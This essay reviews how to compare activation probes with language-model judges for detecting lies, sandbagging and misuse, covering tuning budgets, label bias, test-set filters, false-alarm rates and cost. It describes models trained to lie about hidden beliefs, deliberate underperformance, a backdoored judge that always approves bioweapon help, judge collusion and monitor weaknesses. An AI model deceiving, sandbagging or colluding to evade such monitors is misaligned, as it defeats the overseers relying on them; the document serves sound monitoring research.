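A single score per method doesn't show how many settings were tried to get it. *Show Your Work* (2019), by Dodge and colleagues, proposed instead plotting the expected best validation score against the number of settings tried. In its example of classifying sentence sentiment, logistic regression scored higher when up to 10 settings were tried and a small neural network scored higher beyond that, so researchers with different tuning budgets could have recommended different methods.

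A curve needs no extra experiments, only a record of the ones already done. To estimate the expected best of three tries from nine prompts, a researcher takes the best score in each of the 84 possible groups of three and averages them. Suppose five judge prompts have validation AUROCs of 0.85, 0.86, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.93, and five probe settings have 0.89, 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.91 (invented numbers):

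| Tries | Judge, expected best | Probe, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.902 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.907 |
| 3 | 0.916 | 0.909 |
| 5 | 0.930 | 0.910 |

A paper that tried one judge prompt and five probe settings would on average report 0.884 for the judge and 0.910 for the probe, and conclude that the probe is better. If both get the same number of tries, three or more, the judge scores higher. Beyond that point, more tries barely improve the probe but still improve the judge, so further tuning of the judge would probably widen its lead. Validation scores also depend partly on luck, so the final comparison still needs one test set that was not used for tuning.

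### What counts as an equal budget

Counting tries is the easiest way to equalise budgets, but some tries change much more than others. A new seed is a tiny change that takes no thought, while a new prompt can redefine the task. Testing 2,500 judge prompts to match the architecture search would also be expensive, requiring about 22 million calls to Gemini on the 8,766 short validation prompts in Kramár and colleagues' study.

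Giving both methods the same amount of computing has the opposite effect. Testing one prompt on all those texts takes as much computing as fitting a very large number of probes, so the judge would get hardly any tuning. This budget makes sense when the developer is limited by computing, as might happen in a small laboratory.

Researcher time is usually the fairest measure for a performance claim, because a developer deciding between two methods wants to know what a week of work on each would achieve. It is also the hardest to record. Automated search now does some of the tuning, and the same tool can be used on both methods. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve the prompts of a model that disguised attacks, which raised its success rate from 20% to 26%. They could also have used it to improve the judge's prompt, with a sample of a few hundred validation texts to keep the cost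 down.

Whatever unit is used to measure tuning, exact equality matters less than whether both methods' validation scores have levelled off. A practical rule is to keep tuning each method until doubling the number of tries raises its score by less than the score's standard error. If the money runs out while the judge's score is still rising, the researchers can report this and treat the probe's lead as provisional. A plateau only applies to the kind of change tried, and another kind may still help. Kramár and colleagues' nine prompts mostly traded false alarms for missed attacks, whereas in the lie-detection competition EleutherAI gained far more by splitting the judge's task into steps.

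## Choosing test data that can separate the methods

Even when researchers tune every method equally, their test data can make the comparison uninformative or unfair. If the transcripts make the lies obvious, a good judge catches nearly all of them, and a probe can hardly do better. If a language model supplies the labels, a similar model has an advantage as the judge. If researchers discard ambiguous cases, they remove the ones on which the methods might have differed, and every method scores higher than it would in use.

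### Lies that show in the transcript

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested four detectors on 32 open models. Their first test set, Varied Deception, consists of trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. A system prompt then encouraged the model either to be honest or to lie. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, was given the conversation and the model's written reasoning, but not the system prompt. It rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a lie.

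On 17 of the 32 models, the judge had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.95, so a perfect probe could have beaten it by at most 0.05. On 28 models, the judge beat a linear probe developed at Apollo Research. On the other four (Llama 3.3 70B and three second- and third-generation Gemma models), the judge scored 0.52 to 0.60 and the probe scored 0.74 to 0.84.

Those four models don't write out reasoning before they answer, which probably explains the reversal. The judge could recognise a false answer but had little evidence that the model knew it was false, so it may rarely have given a grade of 8, the threshold Cooney and colleagues set by hand. A lower threshold might have recovered much of the loss. Someone who tested only Llama 3.3 70B would have reported a gain of 0.31 for the probe, but the same comparison with Kimi K2.5 gives a loss of 0.10.

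Probes also score higher when the text reveals the behavior they are meant to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that filtering out revealing text, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered probe AUROC by 8 to 38 points in tests of sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A high score on revealing transcripts is therefore weak evidence that a probe would catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

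### Labels from a language model

Suppose a language model labels 1,000 replies as lies or honest and gets 100 wrong. A judge also gets 100 wrong, and 60 of its errors are the same as the labeller's. A probe gets only 80 wrong, 8 of them shared. Since there are only two possible labels, a detector that shares an error with the labeller agrees with it and gets credit for a correct answer:

| | Judge | Probe |
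|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Disagreements with the labels | 40 + 40 = 80 | 72 + 92 = 164 |
| Measured accuracy | 92.0% | 83.6% |

The probe is better, but the judge appears to win by more than eight points.

These numbers are invented, but language models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges that marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer themselves. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from the same company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favored candidates from their own model family. Differences in the probability that judges assigned to the candidates' text accounted for 61% of that effect. Both papers are about using judges to rank models, so they support the concern about detection labels only by analogy.

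In Hopkins and colleagues' study of fine-tuned lie detectors, five language models labelled examples from each category. In the games category, each model agreed with the majority label at least 95% of the time, but the majority label matched a human annotator's on only six of ten examples. The sample is tiny, but agreement among models isn't enough to validate a label.

Labels made without a judge can be worse. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled sycophancy by whether a user's hint changed the answer, but hints sometimes changed answers at random, and GPT-5's labels were an improvement. If researchers need a model to produce labels, they can at least choose one from a different family than the judge and have people check a random sample, including cases where the labels and the judge agree.

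### A filter that guarantees a perfect judge

Filtering can favour a judge even when every label is correct. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Riya Tyagi and Stefan Heimersheim trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to detect spam. They wanted to measure how well a probe finds a concept when the model itself gets the answer right. So they asked Gemma whether each email was spam, with some worked examples in the prompt, and calculated

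difference = highest logit for "Yes" − highest logit for "No"

A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a token's probability. Taking the maximum covers variants such as "yes" and "Yes". Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only spam emails with a difference above zero and ordinary emails with a difference below zero for evaluation.

The same prompt, used as a baseline on these emails, would get 100% accuracy because the filter removed every email that Gemma misclassified. All the remaining spam has a positive score and all the ordinary email a negative one, so the AUROC would also be 1.0 and no probe could beat the baseline.

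The filter could even reverse the true ranking. Suppose the prompted model classifies 850 of 1,000 emails correctly and a probe classifies 900 correctly. The probe is right on 790 of the emails the model got right and on 110 of the 150 the model got wrong. The filter removes those 150, so the model now scores 100% and the probe 93% (790/850).

The study is about how few positive examples a probe needs and makes no claim of a gain over judges, so this isn't a flaw. It compares ways of training probes, all of which are subject to the same filter. With 1 to 10 spam emails in the training data, adding 1,750 ordinary emails gave the five best probes an average AUROC 0.045 higher than training on equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the advantage disappeared. Having GPT-4o-mini write extra spam helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples.

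The same paper's honesty test uses a filter better suited to a comparison with judges. The test data come from MASK, a benchmark in which a model answers a question first under a neutral prompt and then under pressure to give a false answer. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only questions that Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly at first. Without this step, a false answer under pressure might just be a mistake. The filter checks whether Llama knows the fact, while the detectors have to decide whether it lied. In the spam task, the filter and the detectors made the same judgment.

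### Liars' Bench and its follow-up

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in November 2025 to test detectors on several kinds of lie. It sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four of its datasets:

| Dataset | What counts as a lie |
|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Under instructions, the model claims something false about itself, such as being human |
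| Gender Secret | A model trained to assume the user's gender denies knowing it |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The user states a harmful purpose, and the model picks an answer that contradicts its earlier one |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | The model denies knowing a hazardous fact that it has shown it knows |

Varied datasets are valuable because a judge and a probe can fail on different ones. The lies that judges missed were false denials of hazardous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues report that the benchmark's probes and question-based detectors had near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings.

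Some of the labels are doubtful, however. Harm-Pressure Choice takes its questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues used a model without safety refusals to check the official answers, and also did their own spot checks. The results suggested that roughly a third of WMDP's questions may be faulty. For Llama 3.3 70B, the checking model disagreed with the official answer in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies.

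If all the disputed labels were wrong, Santilli and colleagues' formula for random label errors implies that each detector's margin over chance would shrink to 0.87 + 0.66 − 1 = 0.53 of its true size. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear to have 0.71. This is the pessimistic case, because a disputed label can still be correct. A model that believes a faulty official answer and abandons it under pressure is still contradicting its belief.

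Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a different collection that includes fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested the probes on Liars' Bench. These are the AUROCs of the plain linear probe, along with those of a probe that learned from half of each test dataset:

| Dataset | Mistral, 20% depth | Mistral, 66% depth | Mistral, same-dataset training | Gemma, raw activations | Gemma, SAE features |
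|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gender Secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

No layer was best on every dataset, and SAE features gave no overall advantage. The best type of lie to train on depended on the dataset and the layer, and training on all three types together was never best. The study compares only probes, so it doesn't show whether a judge would have done better.

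The AUROCs of 0.13 and 0.14 mean the probe usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a fabrication and a false denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. The probe may instead have learned the form of the replies. Fabrications assert things, while these lies disclaim knowledge, so a probe that associates lying with assertion would rank the replies backwards. Training a word-count classifier on the same data could test this explanation.

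It would also help with the third column. The probe there used activations at the end of an added question about whether the last reply was deceptive. With training and test data from the same dataset, the probe's high scores could reflect the topic of the question instead of lying.

### Thirteen models with hidden beliefs

In their second test, Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that had learned through training to lie. They found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many of the models' creators had checked only that the behaviour appeared.

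The researchers therefore trained 13 models, combining seven hidden behaviours with two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models and leaving out one combination that didn't lie consistently. For each behaviour, they wrote a system prompt, collected answers to about 2,000 questions under it, had GPT-5.5 correct the answers slightly, and trained the model on them without the prompt. One model reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

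To check the labels, the researchers discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, and they tested two of the three families on new tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of these tasks with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. A comparable model from Liars' Bench did so in 49%.

These are the balanced accuracies on Varied Deception for the two original Qwen models and the medians for the trained liars, with the latter's median AUROCs:

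| Detector | Prompted lies, older / newer Qwen | Trained lies | Trained lies, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with access to reasoning | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.82 | – |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Apollo probe | 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The "Did you lie?" probe uses activations from the model's yes-or-no answer to that question. The last detector asks 50 unrelated questions and fits a classifier to the probabilities of "yes" and "no". (The paper's own starting figures for the two probes, 0.81 and 0.85, match the medians over all 32 models, so they understate the drop on these two.)

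Much of the Apollo probe's failure is due to its threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary instructions. The probe scores only 0.52, but its AUROC equals that of the "Did you lie?" probe. Thresholds also affected the probe's original results. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an apparent mismatch between the published method and its code, the share of lies caught on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

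Training didn't cause every drop either. When the researchers used a system prompt to give an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still had balanced accuracy close to chance, so they couldn't detect this kind of lie even without training. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop does seem to come from training. As explained earlier, the judge's lead comes partly from using reasoning to verify the beliefs.

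### When the detector recognises the model

A test set can also favour a detector by giving it a cue unrelated to lying, such as which model wrote the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied detectors that use text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) and don't need the suspect's activations. Such a detector caught 89% of sandbagging cases (95% interval 82% to 94%) when the data mixed texts from different models, but 2% (0% to 8%) when honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

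A changed threshold could explain part of such a fall. But in another test, the detectors also separated one model's honest texts from another's with high accuracy, which supports the researchers' explanation that they had learned to recognise models. Probes can learn the same shortcut whenever the lies and the honest replies come from differently trained models, as with the two model organisms in *Telling FIBS*.

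Lin and colleagues found a similar problem with a monitoring model, whose suspicion scores largely followed whether answers were wrong (the correlation with correctness was −0.66). They recommend testing on pairs from the same model, controlling for correctness and also comparing honest texts with each other. A black-box method that compares a model's answers across contexts still caught 67% of cases at a 5% false positive rate. *Same Question, Different Lies* explains the idea behind it: a model that lacks an ability should be consistently confused when someone rephrases the question, while a model feigning incompetence may choose different ways to appear weak.

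A probe can also exploit differences between prompts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers followed the same character prompt. If only the false answers had followed such a prompt, a probe could have scored well by detecting the role-play.

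### Building a set where internal access could matter

Lies and honest replies should look alike, and the judge should not be able to identify the lies from general knowledge, so that internal access has a chance to help. Denials of a hidden belief meet both conditions once the model's reasoning is removed. But if the model lies on every question about gender and is honest on every question about hair colour, a classifier trained on those examples can learn to detect the topic rather than the lies.

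Crossing models with topics fixes this. Suppose one model secretly believes that the user is female, another secretly fabricates citations, and both deny everything:

| | "Do you know my gender?" | "Do you fabricate citations?" |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the gender belief | Lie | Honest |
| Model that fabricates citations | Honest | Lie |

With equal numbers in all four cells, a detector that recognises only the topic or only the model has an AUROC of 0.5. A linear classifier that adds the two clues also gets 0.5. A more flexible classifier could memorise which model lies about which topic, so the test should use secrets absent from training. Cooney and colleagues' question set for four of their hidden behaviours allows this design, because questions about one model's secret can serve as honest controls for the others.

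*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if a model always obeys instructions about which answer to give, a probe trained on its answers may learn the prescribed answer instead of the truth. Both would fit the training data and ordinary validation data perfectly, so only test cases in which the two disagree can show which one the probe detects. When the researchers trained a probe on varied contexts that separated the two, it recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000 in the final layer.

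A pilot run with the strongest available judge shows whether a dataset has room for improvement. If the judge scores 0.98, the researchers need a harder kind of case. They shouldn't simply keep the items the judge got wrong, because that would bias the comparison against the judge. In the invented email example, the judge would score 0% on the 150 emails it got wrong and the probe would score 73%, although their overall accuracies were 85% and 90%.

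Researchers should also let the baseline question the model. For example, someone who suspects that the model is hiding a person's gender can ask it for a French translation and check the word endings, which requires no access to activations. A probe that beats a judge limited to the transcript may still do worse than a baseline that can ask such questions. A test set designed to leave the judge without evidence supports only the claim that the probe finds information missing from the transcript. To show that the probe also performs better in deployment, researchers need test cases like those found there, including easy ones.

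### Why the labels are hard to verify

Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, and researchers can't observe that directly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes several ways to mistake other behavior for lying. A model trained to give false answers to anyone named Alice may only have learned a reflex. A model told to play a dishonest secret service agent may treat the task as fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered such a prompt with stage directions about its posture and gaze, which suggests it wasn't trying to fool anyone. In the setting behind Harm-Pressure Choice, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan.

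The cases best suited to testing whether access to a model's internals helps can also be the most doubtful as examples of lying. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Nothing in the prompt contradicts this, so a text-only detector should struggle. But Gemini claimed to be Qwen so persistently that the researchers concluded its belief about itself had probably changed, in which case the claim isn't a lie.

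Asking the model what it believes is also unreliable. Cooney and colleagues asked models about hidden behaviours they had never been trained to have. Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many models trained to lie, falsely claimed to have them in 31 of 160 answers. The two Qwen models did so once and four times.

Written reasoning gives clearer evidence, but labels based on it exclude lies that a model never spells out, which are the lies a probe would be most useful for detecting. Evidence from behaviour, such as the French word endings, avoids this bias but still limits the test to beliefs that show up outside the activations, where a black-box method might also find them.

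## Comparing cost, false alarms and the value of combining methods

A probe that detects fewer cases than a judge can still be the better choice if it costs almost nothing to run. Whether it is better depends on which costs are counted and on how the two methods compare at a false alarm rate a developer would accept. McKenzie and colleagues' study of high-stakes conversations is one of the fullest comparisons of this kind.

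### A probe against ten language models

McKenzie and colleagues call a conversation high-stakes if the text indicates that the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice. They had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and write messages that people in those situations might send. They trained both the probes and the fine-tuned models on about 8,000 of these messages, in four languages. The probes used one layer of Llama-3.3-70B.

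The six test sets came from elsewhere and contain medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, social media posts about mental health, records of tool use and two collections of harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded texts rated 4 to 7 and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes ones. In a manual check, people agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of texts and with each other on 78%.

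The baselines were six prompted Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, plus fine-tuned versions of the four smallest. For the prompted models, the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations, one calling the text high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes. This gave a graded score and avoided refusals. They also wrote four prompts and used development data to choose one for each model, which is more careful tuning than many LLM judges receive.

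The best-known result is a near tie. The probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916, and the best judge, Llama-3.3-70B, had 0.929. The probe beat every model with 1 billion parameters and both versions of Gemma 12B. However, the paper contains two sets of figures for the judges, both for the same six test sets:

| Model | Probe on its activations | Judge, main comparison | Judge, comparison with written reasoning |
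|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.877 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.970 |

If the last column is right, the large judge leads by 0.054 instead of 0.013, and the small judge scores higher, rather than lower, than the probe built on its own activations.

The gap is also wider at a strict threshold. At 1% false positives, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. Prompted Llama-3.1-8B also caught more than the probe, although it had a lower AUROC in the main comparison. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

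### Who received the deployment samples

The probes overtook the 70-billion-parameter judge after further training on labelled texts from the test collections. As few as 32 texts helped. Neither the judge nor the fine-tuned models received such examples, which McKenzie and colleagues list as a limitation.

Adding the examples to the judge's prompt might not make the comparison fair. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tried this at OpenAI with up to 32 examples and a version of GPT-4o. The examples didn't help, and on content moderation, adding more tended to worsen the results. Fine-tuning a text model on the same texts would be a stronger test.

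### A 1% rate from a few hundred texts

Suppose a detector raises 3 alarms on 300 harmless texts. The measured false positive rate is 1%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. At a true rate of 0.2%, three or more alarms would occur about 2.5% of the time, as would three or fewer at a true rate of 2.9%.

McKenzie and colleagues' medical reports include about 302 low-stakes texts, so they could measure the false-alarm rate there with roughly this precision. Their doctor-patient conversations include only about 43. One false alarm in 43 is 2.3%, so a 1% limit allows none, and a detector that raises none on these 43 could still have a false-alarm rate of 8% on similar conversations.

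The share of real cases caught is unreliable for the same reason. With 300 harmless texts, the threshold depends on the three or four that score highest, and a single wrong label among them can move it. The paper's error bars don't include this uncertainty, because they show only how results vary between training runs. The direction of the 12-point gap is still believable, since the prompted judge also did better at low false positive rates on the largest test set, which has about 1,500 low-stakes texts.

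To estimate a rate *p* to within ±*h*, a researcher needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

harmless texts. For a rate of 1%, that means about 1,500 texts for a margin of half a percentage point and about 6,100 for a quarter of a point. These are usually easier to collect than harmful texts, because most ordinary traffic is harmless.

### Comparing at the same false alarm rate

Even with enough data, two detection rates are comparable only if the false alarm rates match. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for a model made by their company, Reflection AI. They divided long agent sessions into chunks, each containing one request or action, and labelled every chunk. They then set each detector's threshold so that at most 5% of harmless validation sessions would raise an alarm. On the test data, the probe and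 a judge based on the model Kimi K3 compared as follows:

| | Probe | Kimi K3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The paper's abstract reports the first row. The 20-point lead somewhat overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks. For a developer who only needs to know which sessions to review, the lead is 1.5 points. The probe does locate harm within a session better, since it also leads when chunks are compared at equal false positive rates. At a stricter false positive rate of 1%, its lead on whole sessions is larger, at 80.2% to 64.9%.

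Those thresholds did not carry over to other data. On isolated requests, the probe at the 1% setting caught 67.6% of the harmful ones and the judge 57.6%, but the probe flagged 2.0% of harmless requests and the judge 0.13%. When Alfano and colleagues compared the methods across false positive rates up to 10%, all three judges outperformed the probe. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled chunks, while the judges had only a prompt, so part of the probe's lead on agent sessions may come from the labels.

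*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To compare classifiers at the same false alarm rate, the researchers set each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then measured how many of about 7,000 attempted attacks got through. A linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks. It nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat a fine-tuned classifier about a third of that size.

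This method makes the results easy to compare, but only for traffic that resembles WildChat. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, so a chemistry student would get more refusals with the probe, even though both methods refuse equally often in general conversation. A second fixed test on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would measure this difference.

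### What counts as the probe's cost

A judge's cost depends on how much it reads and writes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for one session, which in words is

cost = input price × tokens read + output price × number of samples × tokens written per sample

The first term can grow quickly. In a session of 50 messages with 200 tokens each, a judge reads 10,000 tokens if it reads each message once, but 255,000 if it rereads the whole session after each message and can't reuse its earlier computation.

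A probe's arithmetic is tiny by comparison. McKenzie and colleagues estimate about 16,000 operations per token for their probe, 16 billion for a judge with 8 billion parameters and 140 billion for the 70-billion-parameter judge. The often-quoted factor of a million therefore applies to the smaller judge. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, compared with 8 billion for the small Gemma 3 4B. (They assume 46 layers, while McKenzie and colleagues list 62 wider ones for the same model. With those numbers the probe needs about 667,000 operations, still only a twelve-thousandth of the small model's.)

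These estimates leave out the overhead of moving activations and waiting for scores. Alfano and colleagues measured this overhead on a real server with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared the model's four GPUs, total output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth GPU for the probe, total output fell by only 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about a fifth. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports that a lighter probe slowed each token by less than 0.5% and the first token by about 1% to 2%.

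A judge as large as the monitored model could double the total compute. A probe that uses between 0.5% and 5% of capacity needs 20 to 200 times less compute than such a judge, which is a large saving but far below a factor of a million. The saving is smaller if the judge is smaller, or if the developer wants a separate probe for each of many properties. Spanioli and David designed their detectors partly for monitoring many properties, and tested 1,000 detectors at once.

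All of this assumes that the activations already exist. A company that uses someone else's model through an interface usually can't get them, so it would have to run the text through another model first. Training the probe adds to the cost. Kramár and colleagues found that training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so the developer may have to train a new one for each version of the model.

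A judge can sometimes reuse computation as well. McKenzie and colleagues counted the computation the 70-billion-parameter judge needed to process the entire conversation again, although the same model had just processed it. They note that the judge could reuse the earlier computation if the conversation stayed in its original format and the question were added at the end. With a 50-token question after a 1,000-token conversation, the judge would process about 95% fewer tokens, but they did not test how this would affect accuracy.

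### Prompted probing

Tillman and Mossing tested a method between the two, called prompted probing. Like David and Fomin, they added a question to the end of a text and trained a probe on the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer. The model has to process the text again, so a prompted probe takes about as much compute as a judge that answers with one word. But because the question comes last, the model needs to do this only once to answer short questions about many categories.

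The comparison covered prompted probes, ordinary probes and the model's own answer, scored as the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No". The tasks were detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes needed fewer labels than ordinary ones and outperformed the model's own answer once they had enough labels. Every kind of probe detected wrong answers much better than asking the model did.

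The judge and the prompted probe are closely related, although the comparison appears to be between the model's words and its internals. A model computes the logits for "Yes" and "No" as weighted sums of its final activations, so the difference between them is also a weighted sum. In effect, the judge is a linear probe whose weights came from general training, while the prompted probe learned its weights from labels for this task and used an earlier layer. The prompted probe's gain over the judge therefore reflects both the labels and the better layer.

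Tillman and Mossing acknowledge that they put little effort into the prompts, did not let the model reason before answering and had no fine-tuned baseline. They also report that, in an informal comparison, a much smaller moderation model trained on other data did as well as their best methods or slightly better. Their moderation tests contained only 300 and 373 negative examples, so the results give little evidence about performance under strict false alarm limits.

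### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap detector checks everything and passes some cases to an expensive one:

cost per conversation = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, the first stage was a small classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The current version uses a linear probe as the first stage and passes on 5.5%, which brings the total down to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. The paper's headline 40-fold saving combines the factor of eight that came with the probe and a factor of 5.4 from introducing two stages, a newer model and more efficient software.

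Once the first-stage probe uses almost no compute, the total depends on the share of traffic it passes to the judge, and making the probe a thousand times more efficient would save almost nothing more. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that their probes could serve as first filters at false positive rates of 20% to 40%. If most traffic is harmless, the judge would still read about 20% to 40% of it, so total compute would fall by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

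How well a combination works also depends on which cases the probe passes to the second stage. McKenzie and colleagues sent the judge the cases closest to the probe's median score and averaged the two scores. That works when half of the test cases are positive. In real traffic, nearly all cases are harmless, including the median one, and they say they wouldn't recommend the rule for deployment. Cunningham and colleagues pass on only the highest-scoring cases. This suits rare attacks, but the second stage can't catch an attack that the probe scores low.

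Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds. It accepts prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one and sends the rest to Gemini. Their best probe alone had not beaten Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the cascade using Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and overlap, and the researchers drew the cost curve from the test data, so the saving is better supported than the improvement in accuracy.

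Red-teaming results for cascades need similar caution. Anthropic's testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts against the version with a probe and five in 569,000 against the previous version, or 0.005 and 0.009 per thousand attempts. Because the first rate is based on a single event, its interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028, so these counts can't show which version is harder to break.

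A text filter can also serve as the first stage. *StepShield* (2026) checks the steps of AI agents against fixed text patterns and calls a language model only when the result is unclear. The patterns settled 74.2% of steps, which cut the language model's cost by about 74%. A paper that promotes a probe as a first filter should compare it with a text filter and report how many harmful cases each misses at the same total cost.

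### Testing whether the probe adds anything

Researchers often find that a probe and a judge together do better than the judge alone. This is weak evidence that activations contribute something special, because averaging almost any two reasonable detectors helps. Suppose two detectors are equally good, with normally distributed scores, and their errors have correlation ρ. Averaging their scores increases the distance between the two classes, measured in standard deviations, by a factor of

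√(2 / (1 + ρ))

If two detectors each have an AUROC of 0.90, the average of their scores has an AUROC of about 0.91 when ρ is 0.8, 0.93 when it is 0.5 and 0.95 when it is 0.2. A second text classifier whose errors differ from the judge's would produce the same gain as a probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that the probe's results improved even when they combined it with a fine-tuned Gemma model that performed worse than the probe, as one would expect from this formula.

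The fair test compares the judge plus the probe with the judge plus a second text signal that takes little compute, such as a small fine-tuned model or a word-count classifier. Both pairs should get the same training data, and the researchers should choose the weights on validation data.

Cunningham and colleagues come close to this by combining their Haiku-based classifier once with the probe and once with the smaller text classifier. Adding the probe let through far fewer attacks than using the Haiku-based classifier alone, while adding the smaller classifier improved results only modestly. The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did, so the probe's errors were probably more independent.

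Two things weaken the comparison. The probe was more accurate than the small classifier, so it would have helped more even if its errors had been just as correlated. The researchers also chose the weights for each pair on the test set, although they found that equal weights did nearly as well for the pairs with a probe. A text classifier as accurate as the probe and built on a model from a different family would be a stronger baseline.

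Combining a probe with a judge can add little when both use the same model. Tillman and Mossing trained a classifier on both the prompted probe's score and the model's own yes-or-no answer, and it did little better than the stronger of the two, probably because both scores come from the same computation on the same text. In the lie-detection competition, white-box access added 0.019, but part of that gain came from a larger second judge, so we can't tell from it whether activations add anything.

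### Does a probe have to beat a judge?

Few people think a probe for harmful requests must outperform a judge to be useful. A probe that nearly matches a judge can screen all traffic, and researchers can check its alarms against the text. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, an essay critical of deception probes, calls this use highly reasonable. People disagree about deception probes, which supporters expect to become necessary even if judges do better today.

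*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a judge strong enough to check an advanced model might not be trustworthy, and a trustworthy one might be too weak. To illustrate the first problem, the team trained a model that judges safety accurately, except that it always approves transcripts in which it helped with biological weapons. A linear probe has no goals, so a model can't persuade it to cooperate. Tillman and Mossing add that a judge's prompt might act as a signal to collude, which can't happen with a probe that uses only the activations from the original conversation.

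FAR.AI's team also trained a model that uses the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and denies having any such goal. A judge's questions revealed nothing, but counting words in the physics answers would reveal the habit at once, so the example shows the limits of questioning, not of black-box methods in general. The first problem would also be less serious with a judge from another developer. The team reports no probe results for either model and accepts that researchers still have to show that white-box methods at least match black-box ones in typical cases.

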